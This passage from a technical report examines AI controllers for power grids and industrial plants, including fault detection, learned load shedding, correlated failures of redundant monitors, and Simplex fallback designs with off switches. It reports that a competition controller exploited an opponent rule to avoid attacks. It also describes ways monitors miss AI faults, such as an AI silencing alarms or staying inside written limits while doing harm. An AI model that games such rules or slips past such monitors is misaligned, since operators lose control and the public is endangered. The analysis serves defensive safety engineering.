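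One remedy is to adjust the alarm to recent conditions. For each error, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) estimates how often a larger one would occur in earlier, ideally normal, data. An engineer can then choose a false-alarm rate directly, and the method adjusts as the usual size of the errors changes.

A detector that adjusts too quickly can hide a slow fault. Suppose the tank's detector relearned the normal rise every day from the previous six nights. It would gradually treat the failing sensor's readings as normal, and the running total would reach only 6.7 centimetres by the twelfth night. The tank would overflow without an alarm. It is safer to keep a fixed reference, such as the balance of water entering and leaving, and to relearn only after staff have checked that the equipment is sound.

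Drift can also affect many sites together, especially if they share a detector and a supplier retrains it for all of them at once. If the new training data include an undiscovered fault, every site could lose its warning of that fault on the same day. A detector trained on the same data as the AI controller it monitors may also miss the same faults as the controller. Anyone able to alter the readings can also make a fault look like normal operation.

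### Why time matters more than accuracy

An alarm prevents damage only if somebody can act on it before the fault spreads. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure for critical infrastructure is the time from the start of a fault to its containment. This includes the time to detect the fault, check and understand the alarm, pass it to the right person, approve and carry out a response, and confirm that the response worked. Most AI security research measures only the detector's accuracy or speed.

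Suppose a fault spreads to other equipment after 25 minutes. One detector is more accurate, but it needs 20 minutes of data before it can raise an alarm.

| | More accurate detector | Faster detector |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 99% | 90% |
| Time to raise the alarm | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time for staff to check, decide and act | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detection-to-containment time | 32 minutes | 14 minutes |
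| Faults contained before they spread | 0% | 90% |

The staff's 12 minutes matter as much as the detector's speed. MOMENT took about 13 milliseconds to process one set of engine readings and the small network took 0.3 milliseconds, but that difference is trivial if an operator then needs ten minutes to work out what the alarm means. False alarms make this worse, because staff who have checked 300 alarms and found one real fault will probably check the next one more slowly. A less sensitive detector that also identified the faulty sensor and the valve to close could help staff contain more faults than a more sensitive one that only raised an alarm.

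The time available to act on a warning varies widely. In Ohio in 2003, even a slow detector would have been early enough if someone had acted on its alarm. In Spain, a warning was useful only before the cascade started. The Blue Cut inverters disconnected before any operator could have responded to an alarm, so only equipment that reacts correctly by itself can protect against such failures.

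## Can AI stop a cascading failure once it has started?

After the first failure in a power grid, the next can follow within a second or after half an hour. To stop the cascade, an AI has to find a good response and carry it out in that time. Researchers have tried this mainly on simulated grids, with programs that cut off some customers, reroute power or split the grid into parts.

### How long there is to act

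| Time after the disturbance | What happens | What responds today | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 seconds | A short circuit disturbs the grid | Relays detect it and circuit breakers disconnect the line | Better relay settings, chosen in advance |
| 0.1 to 30 seconds | Frequency or voltage collapses, or generators fall out of step | Generators adjust their output and relays cut off customers | A better choice of where to cut demand, and by how much |
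| Minutes to half an hour | Overloaded lines heat up | Operators relieve the lines, or protection disconnects them | A fast search for other routes |
| Hours | Operators restart the grid | Operators follow a restoration plan | A better order of steps |

Frequency can collapse fastest. When a power station fails, the spinning parts of the other generators supply the missing power and slow down, which lowers the frequency. At first it falls by

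f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S) hertz per second

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost generation and S is the capacity of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning parts could supply full output. If a 60-hertz grid with 50,000 megawatts of running capacity and an H of 4 seconds loses 3,000 megawatts, the frequency falls by 0.45 hertz per second. It reaches 59.5 hertz, a typical level for relays to start cutting off customers, in about 1.1 seconds. If half the capacity were solar panels, which have no spinning parts, that time would be about 0.55 seconds.

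A voltage collapse can begin when a short circuit stalls the motors in thousands of air conditioners, which then draw a heavy current and hold the voltage down after protective equipment has cleared the fault. *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that such events usually last 5 to 30 seconds and that a controller must respond in less than half a second.

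Overloaded lines leave more time, about 24 minutes for the critical line in Ohio in 2003.

### Predicting whether the grid will survive the next outage

Control-room computers already test what would happen if a line failed. A common approximation is

new flow on line A = old flow on line A + L × flow on the lost line

where L is the share of the lost line's power that moves to line A. In the earlier example of three identical lines, L is 0.5, because the two remaining lines share the lost line's load equally.

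This calculation is fast, but it ignores voltage, so it would have missed the main danger in Spain in 2025. Fuller simulations are slower, and the number of cases grows quickly as more lines fail together. A test grid with 186 lines has 186 possible single outages, 17,205 pairs and more than a million groups of three. Each outage in a cascade also changes the grid, so earlier results go out of date.

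A learned model could choose which cases to simulate in full. Suppose 20 of the 17,205 pairs are dangerous, and the model flags 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the safe ones. The computer simulates about 880 pairs, a twentieth of the total, but misses one dangerous pair. This screening is worthwhile only if there is no time to simulate every pair.

Prediction is harder over longer periods. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* reports on models trained to judge which actions would help a simulated grid survive outages 3 to 17 hours later. The models scored 0.57 to 0.61, where random ranking scores 0.5. The paper cautions that other models might do better, and *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) pursues one alternative, building on large pre-trained models.

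### Cutting demand within seconds

Load shedding means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Utilities usually leave it to relays that disconnect a fixed amount of demand when the voltage at a substation stays below a threshold for a set time. Each relay acts quickly and needs no communication link, but it has no information about other substations. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* that such schemes usually cut off far more demand than necessary.

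The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, developed a reinforcement learning alternative with Google and others. Huang, Chen and colleagues define the problem as follows:

- The state is what the controller observes: recent voltages across the grid and the share of demand still connected at each substation it controls.
- The action, at each time step, is to cut between 0 and 20 percent of the original demand at each of those substations.
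- The reward is −c₁ × (voltage shortfall) − c₂ × (demand cut) − c₃ × (penalty for pointless cuts).

The shortfall is how far a substation's voltage is below its recovery target at that moment. One second after protection clears the fault, the target is 90 percent of normal, so a substation at 82 percent adds 0.08. If any voltage is still below 95 percent after four seconds, the controller receives a very large penalty instead. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ determine how much demand the controller will disconnect for a faster recovery.

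Training means making random changes to a neural network, simulating the results and adjusting the network towards the changes that earn more reward. On test grids of 39 and 300 connection points, the trained network performed comparably to a method that calculated the best plan from a model of the grid, and it computed its actions about 100 times faster.

*Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) then tested the approach on a synthetic version of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 connection points. The controller could cut demand around Houston, Dallas, Austin and San Antonio every 0.1 seconds. It was trained on 14,000 scenarios and tested on 56,000 new ones, with faults in new places and different patterns of generation and demand.

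The AI cut demand at better times and places than the relays did, and on average it cut 26 percent less. After one fault near Dallas, it restored the voltage by cutting about 1,300 megawatts, while the relays cut more than 1,750 megawatts and still didn't bring the voltage back to the required level.

In the 37,038 test scenarios that needed some customers cut off, the AI earned a higher reward than the relays 94.1 percent of the time, and the relays did as well or better in the other 2,170 or so. The 99.7 percent in the abstract matches the training scenarios, not the test scenarios. The AI also cut off customers in 48 of the 18,962 scenarios that needed no cuts. At that rate, a grid with 1,000 such faults a year would have two or three needless cuts.

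All 56,000 scenarios used the same model of how the grid's equipment behaves, so an error in that model would affect all of them. For example, real air conditioners might stall more easily than the simulated ones.

A central controller also creates a new common cause of failure. A relay with a wrong setting affects one substation, but this controller could disconnect all the demand under its control in four cities within half a second, in five steps of 20 percent. Separate controllers would avoid that, but *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that uncoordinated local AI, like the relays, can cut too much demand in one area and leave another without enough voltage. PNNL's team trained a controller for each area and then trained them together.

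### Rerouting power

Switching at substations can relieve an overloaded line without cutting off any customers. Many substations have two busbars, the metal bars that join lines, generators and customers, and operators can move connections from one bar to the other. This costs almost nothing, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of connections. A substation with four lines, two generators and one customer connection has 55 useful arrangements, and a large one can have more than 65,000.

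RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, has held competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. Each program controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 event, which tested programs on 24 separate weeks. A program scored 0 if it did no better than leaving the grid alone and 80 if it completed a week. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. A team from Baidu won with 59.26, compared with about 25 for RTE's rule-based program. In nine of the weeks, mostly in winter when demand was high, no program lasted to the end.

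The other track varied the amount of renewable energy. Baidu won again with a score of 51.06, and a program that used no learning came second with 49.32. That program simulated 200 promising actions and chose the best. All the leading learned programs also simulated their actions before taking them. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a program based on AlphaZero, the game-playing AI, won in 2022, but the second- and third-placed programs used no learning. The 2023 winner combined learning with conventional optimisation.

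*A Rollout-Based Approach* reports on an entry to the 2026 event, which used a grid with 118 connection points. The controller chose actions by simulating their effects 10 minutes ahead and completed 189 of 208 final test weeks. Earlier versions included learned components, but the team detected no benefit from them.

The simulated check made a big difference. In the team's own 764 test runs, an optimiser alone completed 70, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. The full controller, which simulated the same optimiser's proposals before acting on them, completed 706, or 631 with the optimiser removed.

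Some of the controller's success came from a competition rule. The opponent cancelled an attack on a region if one of the lines it could attack there was already disconnected, so the controller kept one line in each region out of service. This cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The controller still completed 679 runs without this tactic. On a real grid, the tactic wouldn't prevent storm damage, and disconnecting three lines would reduce spare capacity.

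The controller made 99 percent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. These times are short enough to deal with an overloaded line but much too long to stop a collapse of frequency or voltage.

The competitions test prevention more than containment, because a run ends as soon as any customer loses power. Cutting power to some customers in time could have averted the 2003 blackout, but a program that did so in the competitions would have lost.

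### Larger grids

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested three standard learning methods on RL2Grid, a benchmark from MIT, RTE and other research groups and grid operators. Each test simulated a month of operation, with 50 switching actions to choose from on the easiest level. The researchers also added simple rules from operators' practice, such as doing nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its limit. The table shows the highest average share of the month that any method survived.

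| Grid | Learning alone | Learning with a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with unexpected outages | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with planned maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with unexpected outages and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The researchers limited training to 48 hours, so some of the poor results could reflect too little computing time. They also deliberately used basic methods, as a starting point for others. But real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of connection points, and the fall from 0.99 to 0.29 between 14 and 36 substations suggests that good results on tiny grids may not carry over to them.

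More advanced methods do very well on the small grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested a program that, like AlphaZero, explores sequences of future actions before choosing one. On 14 substations it kept the grid running for 98.43 percent of a four-week period, compared with 91.80 percent for the best method without search and 10.5 percent for doing nothing. It learned most reliably when its only input was the load on each line. Adding voltages and other measurements slowed the learning, but a controller needs them to respond to a voltage collapse.

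Graph neural networks may help with large grids because their structure copies the map of the grid, so each part of the network exchanges information mainly with its neighbours. Three of the top ten programs in the 2020 robustness track used them, but none of the top three did. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a more limited use, in which a graph network suggests an arrangement for a conventional optimiser to start from.

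Language models can work with grid simulators too. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that tries a repair, simulates the result and tries again, for up to 50 rounds. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is too high in two places, and lowers the settings of some generators. The tests covered 39 failures on grids of 14, 30 and 57 connection points. Even an agent that handled all 39 correctly could have a true failure rate of about one in 13. If each round took five seconds, 50 rounds would take about four minutes, which is fast enough to advise on an overloaded line but too slow for a voltage collapse. *Grid-Agent* (2025), which combines language models with numerical solvers, describes its system as an exploration, not a finished product.

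### Splitting the grid and restarting it

If operators can't hold a grid together, they may be able to limit the blackout by splitting it deliberately, which engineers call controlled islanding. Each part, or island, needs enough generation for its demand, and its generators must stay in step with each other. Suppose one split would leave an island with 3,500 megawatts of demand and 3,000 of generation, while another would include generators that supply 400 more. The second requires cutting only 100 megawatts of demand instead of 500, but it is worse if the extra generators are already falling out of step with the rest. The best split depends on where the disturbance started, so plans made in advance may not fit.

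AI could quickly compare many ways of splitting the grid, but there is little evidence of how well this works. PNNL built controlled islanding, or deliberate splitting, into its simulator, but the performance figures in its final project report are for other emergency measures. RL2Grid treats any split as a failure that ends the run, so a program trained there learns to avoid splitting the grid and gets no practice at doing it well.

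Restoring a grid takes hours, so a good plan matters more than speed. Operators start a few power stations that need no outside supply, connect lines, and then reconnect customers in small blocks so that the frequency doesn't drop too far. When power returns to a district, its heaters and refrigerators all start together, so a block can draw far more power than normal. Operators could reconnect ten substations in more than 3.6 million orders, and a program could simulate many of them while staff prepare the next step.

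People also rarely practise restoration on a real grid. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues observe in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (2021) that some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. AI advice could be valuable during restoration, and staff would have time to check it. However, the experiments described above don't test restoration, and a planning program would need computers and communication links that still work in a blackout.

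### Limits and unfamiliar conditions

Researchers have tried several ways to keep a learned controller within safe limits. One common method changes the goal during training to

reward − λ × (violations − allowance)

and raises λ for as long as the violations exceed the allowance. This makes violations expensive, but it works on averages, so the controller can still break a limit in a particular emergency. When Marchesini and colleagues tried the method on the 14-substation grid, the controller performed poorly and overloaded lines even more than controllers without the constraint. They suspect that the constraint made learning too difficult.

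Vu and colleagues tested two approaches to safe load shedding on a grid with 39 connection points. One used constraints like these, and the other used a barrier function, a penalty that grows steeply as the voltage approaches its limit. The Texas controller also had a filter that blocked unhelpful actions. Blocking an action protects more firmly than penalizing it, but only against dangers that engineers thought of.

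Unfamiliar conditions remain a weakness for AI programs. In the 2020 competition, programs trained on grids with 10 to 30 percent renewable energy. At least one program completed each test week at 17 or 22 percent, but no program completed seven of the weeks at 27 or 32 percent, the latter just outside the training range. High renewable output also makes a grid harder to run, so the results don't show how much unfamiliarity contributed to the failures, but a real cascade is likely to be both difficult and unfamiliar.

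PNNL kept the relays as a backup with a longer delay. This protects customers if the AI does nothing, but the relays act later than they would without the AI. They also can't reconnect customers whom the AI has cut off by mistake.

### From simulation to a live grid

All the results above come from simulations. PNNL came closest to practical use. Its *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) describes tests on a model with 20,000 connection points and on models and data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. Compared with current industry practice, response time improved by about 20 percent and the amount of generation disconnected fell by 70 percent. The team also linked its software to a commercial monitoring tool. But the AI did not control PacifiCorp's grid, and the report lists no follow-on funding.

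Learned voltage control followed a similar path. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported promising results on a simulated grid of 14 connection points. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, tried grids of up to 500 connection points and concluded that the methods needed more research before they could consistently beat conventional control.

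### Should relays and operators stay in charge?

Relays are fast, and engineers can test each one completely. Operators can use knowledge that no simulator contains, such as a phoned-in report of a fire under a line. Cassiadoro and colleagues list what control-room staff need before they accept a new tool, including accuracy, a clear message, round-the-clock availability and a way to take over by hand if it fails. Marot and colleagues also expect AI to assist operators rather than run the grid alone.

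The opposing argument is that cascades develop faster than operators can respond. PNNL (2021) presented its emergency control as a way to act within seconds of a disturbance, when responding to alarms by hand can be too slow. During the cascade in Spain, an operator would barely have had time to read a recommendation, let alone take over from a faulty AI.

That argument supports automatic control, but the controller doesn't have to be a neural network. According to PNNL's final report, engineers usually set emergency actions at least a day ahead and base them on the worst case. An AI could recalculate those settings every hour from current conditions, and engineers could check them before the relays use them. If the AI failed, the relays would keep their last approved settings. This approach would lose some of the benefit of the Texas controller, which adjusts its cuts as the voltage recovers,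 but it would avoid giving one program direct control over demand in several cities.

AI advice is currently better suited to overloaded lines, because a program can simulate its proposal in under a second and an operator has minutes to approve it. A utility could let the program act alone if nobody responds in time, provided engineers had approved that kind of action beforehand.

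## How can redundancy keep an AI error from becoming a shared failure?

A utility that lets an AI act without approval needs something to catch the AI's mistakes. A second program can monitor the AI, but it helps only if the two make different mistakes. It is often safer to install a simple controller that engineers fully understand and that takes over whenever the AI brings the process too close to danger. Each arrangement protects a single site, so a region with many such sites also has to make sure they don't all lose their AI, or switch it off, at the same time.

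### Two monitors that miss the same faults

Suppose a plant has two monitors, and each misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent of faults (0.1 × 0.1). Monitors that learned from the same data will often miss the same faults. If each misses a share p of faults and their misses have a correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Adding the second monitor cuts missed faults from 10 percent to 5.5 percent, while its owner may have expected 1 percent.

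| Second monitor | Faults it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, same data | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Similar model, same data | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Different model, mostly different data | 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| Weaker monitor with its own sensors | 20% | 0 | 2% |
| Much weaker monitor with its own sensors | 30% | 0 | 3% |

A crude monitor that misses three faults in ten can therefore add more protection than a good one that misses one in ten, so a buyer who compared only accuracy could choose the wrong one.

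### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority answer wins. Engineers once hoped that these versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs for an imaginary missile-defence system. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 random tests, every version ran the same million tests. Six never failed in those million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

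If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but they did so on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities failed on some of the same tests, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

The shared faults were mistakes that anyone might make at a difficult point. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one programmer tested for 0 degrees but forgot 180. The specification was clear, so better instructions would not have helped much. Chen recently found that there are some mathematics problems every language model gets wrong, which suggests a similar pattern in AI.

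Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. They cautioned that they had tested only one small problem. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it.

AI makes it easier to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment by giving the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometric mistake, using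 the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Part of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures. About 56 percent of single programs had no failures, compared with 68 percent of the groups of three.

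*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. A vote of five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent versions would have given. When the same model wrote all five, the vote achieved 24 percent of that gain. The versions also failed together more often on extreme inputs, which a plant's protection most needs to handle. The study's twelve models are well behind today's best, but the stronger ones still tended to repeat their own mistakes.

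When failures must be extremely rare, tests can't prove that two programs fail independently, though they can reveal that they don't. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two controllers each mishandle one emergency in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency in 100 million. Engineers would need about 300 million emergencies without a joint failure to confirm a rate that low.

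Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers create diversity deliberately. They look for ways two parts could fail together and change one of the designs to remove them. Applied to AI, this approach suggests backing it up with a system that works in a completely different way.

### A fallback controller

Sha (2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. A company wants to use a fast new sorting program that nobody has proved correct, so it adds a check on the output and a slow, simple program that engineers have proved correct. If the new program's output fails the check, the simple program sorts the list instead, so the result is always right, whatever is wrong with the new program.

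Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi had already applied the idea to factories, under the name Simplex, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). They pointed out that voting among copies of the same software gives no protection against a shared design error and also creates an upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one of three voting computers, the other two outvote it and nothing improves, but if they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

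In Simplex, the fallback controller doesn't have to perform as well as the advanced one. Sha and colleagues compare the fallback to an aircraft's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keeps passengers alive. They also built a demonstration in which a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members put bugs into the control software. Control of the pendulum never got worse than it was under the fallback.

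Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet. An automatic system predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller here was a person, but the method works the same way for an AI.

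### One control cycle

The pressure in a distillation column has to stay below 10 bar, and an AI adjusts the column's vapour valve every five seconds. With the heat on full and the valve closed, the pressure rises by at most 0.04 bar a second. The fallback controller cuts the heat and opens the valve, which stops the rise within 20 seconds. The pressure could climb another 0.8 bar in that time, so the fallback can always protect the column if it takes over in the safe region, at 9.2 bar or less.

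The AI must hand over a little earlier, because the pressure could rise another 0.2 bar before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this margin, the fastest possible change multiplied by the length of a time step, as a common way to decide when to switch. Here it gives a limit of 9.0 bar. A cycle then works like this:

1. The sensor reads 8.95 bar.
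2. The AI proposes closing the valve a little further.
3. The monitor calculates the highest pressure possible at the next check, 9.15 bar. The fallback could still recover from there, so the monitor lets the command through.
4. Five seconds later the sensor reads 9.10 bar. The next reading could be 9.30 bar, so the monitor discards the AI's command and gives the fallback control.
5. The pressure peaks at 9.90 bar at worst and then falls.

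The column's safety instrumented system stays separate and shuts the plant down only if all this fails.

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI, but they do have to show four things about the rest:

- From anywhere in the safe region, the fallback keeps the pressure below 10 bar, even if it is rising as fast as it can.
- The monitor has the true pressure. If the sensor can read 0.1 bar too low, the limit has to drop to 8.9 bar.
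- The monitor and fallback still run if the AI's program crashes or takes up all the computer's time.
- The figures remain true as the plant ages. If the valve gets stiff and the fallback needs 30 seconds, the pressure in the example could reach 10.3 bar.

Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't need to repeat the proof when the primary controller changes. A supplier can retrain the AI every month, and the same fallback will still protect the column. But the guarantee covers only the limits that engineers wrote down. An AI that keeps the chlorine dose slightly too low, but within those limits, will never trigger the switch to the fallback.

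### What the fallback costs

The AI can use only the part of the plant's range that engineers can prove safe. In the column, for example, if engineers could prove only that the pressure rises by no more than 0.06 bar a second, the switch would have to happen at 8.5 bar. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) identifies this restriction as a limit of Simplex and proposes several fallbacks with safe regions that depend on the situation.

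A plant has dozens of linked temperatures, flows and pressures, so calculating the safe region in advance may be impractical. The system can instead simulate, before each AI action, whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe afterward, and switch to the fallback if it could not. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace a prior proof that the fallback is safe. The check is only as good as the simulator, and it is weaker still if the AI was trained on the same one.

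Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a learned controller on a simulated grid. A fixed program simulated each action the controller proposed and blocked unsafe ones. Learned controllers without this shield were brittle under stress, while safety rules alone were too cautious.

Engineers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which it never does, and a new one in which it does after retraining. If the AI got control back as soon as the pressure fell below 9.0 bar, control could switch back and forth every few seconds. It is safer to wait until the pressure has been well below the limit for some time. If many sites share the model, it is safer still to wait until someone knows why it went wrong, because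 the supplier can then warn the other sites.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such designs as separating an AI's capability from its authority. However complex the AI is, its permission to act depends on a mechanism that engineers can check.

### AI as a check on conventional equipment

Diversity can also help when an AI checks ordinary equipment. A fixed tank-level alarm and an AI that monitors the pump's sound have little in common, so they should seldom miss the same fault. If the alarm misses 10 percent of faults and the AI independently misses 20 percent, about 2 percent would get past both.

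That benefit depends on the AI and the old alarm each being able to raise an alert alone. If both must detect a fault before an alert is raised, the plant misses every fault that either one misses, which is 28 percent of faults (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). An AI that can silence the old alarm, perhaps to reduce false alarms, would make the plant worse at detecting faults than it was without the AI. An AI that can only add alarms can't do this, although its false alarms will still take up staff time.

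AI could also help test control code. An engineer writes the shutdown logic, a coding agent writes a second version from the same specification, and a computer runs both on a million simulated upsets. The engineer then investigates every case where the two versions disagree. The second version never runs in the plant, so its own bugs do no harm there. This test would miss mistakes that both versions share, and the experiments above suggest there would be some.

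Comparing two programs is safest when the system has an obvious safe state. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. A power grid has no such state, since disconnecting customers is itself a failure.

### Staged updates and different suppliers

A fallback at each site limits the damage a faulty AI can do there, but a defect shared by all the sites would still make them lose their AI at the same time. The cheapest way to prevent that is to install updates in stages. Suppose a supplier with 100 customers updates five sites and waits two weeks, which gives 70 site-days of experience. If a defect appears on 5 percent of site-days, there is a 97 percent chance of finding it before the other 95 sites install the update. If it appears on 0.1 percent of site-days, the chance is only 7 percent. A defect that appears only during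 a drought will stay hidden until a drought occurs.

Sha and colleagues add a step before the switch, in which the new program runs beside the old one on live data and engineers monitor its output without using it. The old program stays available so that the system can switch back automatically. When an update repairs a dangerous fault, staging the rollout leaves the last sites with that fault for weeks longer.

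Using different suppliers protects against defects that testing misses, but the number of suppliers matters. In the table, a region has twenty water works and needs at least twelve of them running. Each supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a defect that stops all its customers, and the suppliers fail independently.

| Suppliers | Works that each supplier runs | Chance a year of a shortage |
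|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 and 10 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 7, 7 and 6 | 0.000003 |

With two suppliers, a shortage is twice as likely as with one, though less severe, because losing either leaves only ten works. With three, the region can lose any one of them and still have thirteen works. The gain is smaller if the suppliers' models share weaknesses. If a tenth of each supplier's failures struck all three at once, the chance of a shortage would be about 0.0001, still a tenth of the chance with one supplier.

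Using control systems from different suppliers is expensive. Sha and colleagues describe a factory with controllers from five vendors, each with a different programming interface and communication method. Connecting one new machine cost several times the machine's price. Staff also have to learn every system, and each supplier has fewer customers to learn about faults from. No single plant has much reason to pay for this diversity, since the benefit goes to the region.

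### Running without the cloud or the AI

Many shared failures come from the service that runs the model. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask whether a supplier's product can run on site without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud, and to keep control over when AI features are on. A plant can test whether the product runs offline by disconnecting it on a quiet day.

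The guidance suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate vibration sensors or their own senses, so that they keep their manual skills. Drills also help, but a drill at one site doesn't test a shared failure. Suppose running a works by hand takes two extra people per shift and the utility has ten to spare. A drill at any one site would succeed, but if all twenty of the utility's works lost their AI on the same day, it could staff only five. An exercise covering all twenty, even on paper, would reveal the shortage.

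### When every site switches over at once

A supplier that finds a dangerous defect may want to turn off its AI everywhere immediately. But a remote off switch can cause the kind of synchronised response it is meant to prevent.

Suppose 300 waterworks, each with 2 megawatts of pumps, use an AI that lets their tanks run down in the afternoon and refills them at night, when electricity is cheap. At 5 p.m. the AI's supplier switches it off, and each site falls back on a simple rule that starts the pumps whenever the tank is less than half full. Nearly all the tanks are, so nearly 600 megawatts of pumps start within a minute, just as the evening peak begins. The fallbacks strain the grid even though each one works properly.

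A random delay of up to 30 minutes at each site would slow the increase to about 20 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid operator time to respond. It would also leave the defective AI in control for an average of 15 minutes longer. If that is too dangerous, each site could first lock its pumps at their current settings and switch to the fallback after the delay, since a tank can usually go half an hour without pump adjustments.

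Some processes can't wait. The column's monitor has to act within one five-second cycle, and a random delay would invalidate its safety proof. If a heatwave pushes many such plants out of their safe regions at once, they will all switch over automatically. The grid or gas network then needs enough spare capacity to absorb the change.

The fallback is also less efficient. At Yokkaichi, the AI maintained the column's liquid level with 40 percent less steam, so going back to manual control would raise that steam use by two-thirds. A region that had sized its energy supply around the AI's savings would lose them all at once, possibly during the emergency that caused the switch.

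The off switch can itself become a shared point of failure, because a mistaken command or an intruder with access to it could remove the AI from every site. The switch's effect therefore matters as much as who controls it. A false command wastes energy and strains the grid if the switch hands control to a local fallback, but it cuts off the water if the switch stops the process.

The remote switch also needs a rule for a lost connection. If the AI keeps running, the supplier can't stop it until the connection returns. If it turns itself off, every outage makes all the affected sites switch over at once. A monitor at each site largely avoids this dilemma because it can stop a dangerous AI without a connection, so the remote switch doesn't have to act quickly.

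Units within one plant that depend on each other may need to switch together, and Sha and colleagues propose a procedure for that. It is usually better for units across a region not to switch together.

### What the rules ask for

The December 2025 guidance is the most direct official advice on AI in industrial control. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it. It asks owners to:

- make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
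- set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, for example when its accuracy falls too low;
- limit AI that controls equipment without a person's approval;
- add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, to existing safety procedures.

All of this guidance is voluntary, including its warnings about cascading failures and about language models making safety decisions. It addresses individual owners and doesn't cover how many other sites use the same model. The closest it comes is to recommend that suppliers explain where their models come from and where they run, and warn customers if they find that the AI can act wrongly.

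Nuclear regulators have the most experience with shared software faults. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a policy on them since 1993. The current version, *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, requires applicants to show that they have identified and addressed their plant's vulnerabilities to digital common-cause failure, and to analyse each failure they postulate. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how the agency's reviewers should judge this work.

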